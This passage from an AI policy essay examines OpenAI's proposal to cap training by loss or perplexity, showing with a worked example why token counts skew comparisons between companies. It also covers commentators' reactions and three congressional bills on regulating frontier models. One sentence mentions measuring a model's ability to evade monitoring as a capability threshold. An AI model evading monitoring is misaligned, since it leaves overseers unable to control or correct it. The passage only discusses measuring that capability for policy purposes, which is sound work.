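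Comparing different companies' results is also difficult, as Davidmanheim (2026) noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a LessWrong post published on the day of Pachocki's article. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200 nats. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens, its average loss is 2.0 and its perplexity is 7.4. If the other uses 125 tokens, its average loss is 1.6 and its perplexity is 5.0, so it looks better even though it predicts the passage no better. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would fix this, but each company also tests on its own private code, so for now outsiders can compare only how fast the companies' curves fall.

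The measure still has uses despite these objections. Kaplan himself called loss "an excellent research tool", and Pachocki had said that limits should use other measurements too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought it was a good candidate to be one of several measures. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI whistleblower in 2024, thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had. Anthropic wanted to combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is closest to what Altman and Brockman's first threshold was supposed to address.

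Their proposal had a more basic gap, because they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that didn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in a comment on the post, *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026). That goes a little too far, since a limit that moves is still a limit if somebody other than the developer decides when to move it. But OpenAI had named only the measure and hadn't said who would make that decision.

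### Three bills in Congress

The three bills before Congress in early December would each create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet", and none had passed.

Representative Lori Trahan, who had written to Altman about whistleblowers in 2024, sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Her revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow.

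Schiff's bill is the closest to what Altman asked for in 2023 and the hardest to reconcile with what he has said since. OpenAI's June blueprint would not let regulators approve or block a model. The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, could give legal force to the limits that Altman and Brockman had just proposed. Lehane had written in September that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", even if the company would have designed it differently. That statement could apply to all three proposals, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to any of them.

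Preemption remains a likely point of conflict. OpenAI's blueprint would override state laws, while Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can add to. He also thinks a company that complies with federal rules should still be liable if it carelessly causes harm. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. OpenAI took nearly the opposite position on liability in 2025, when it wanted protection for companies that joined a voluntary programme.

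Any bill would also need either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. If the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models kept falling at the rate METR measured, it would drop by 0.23 in that time, about as much as it fell between GPT-3.5 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.
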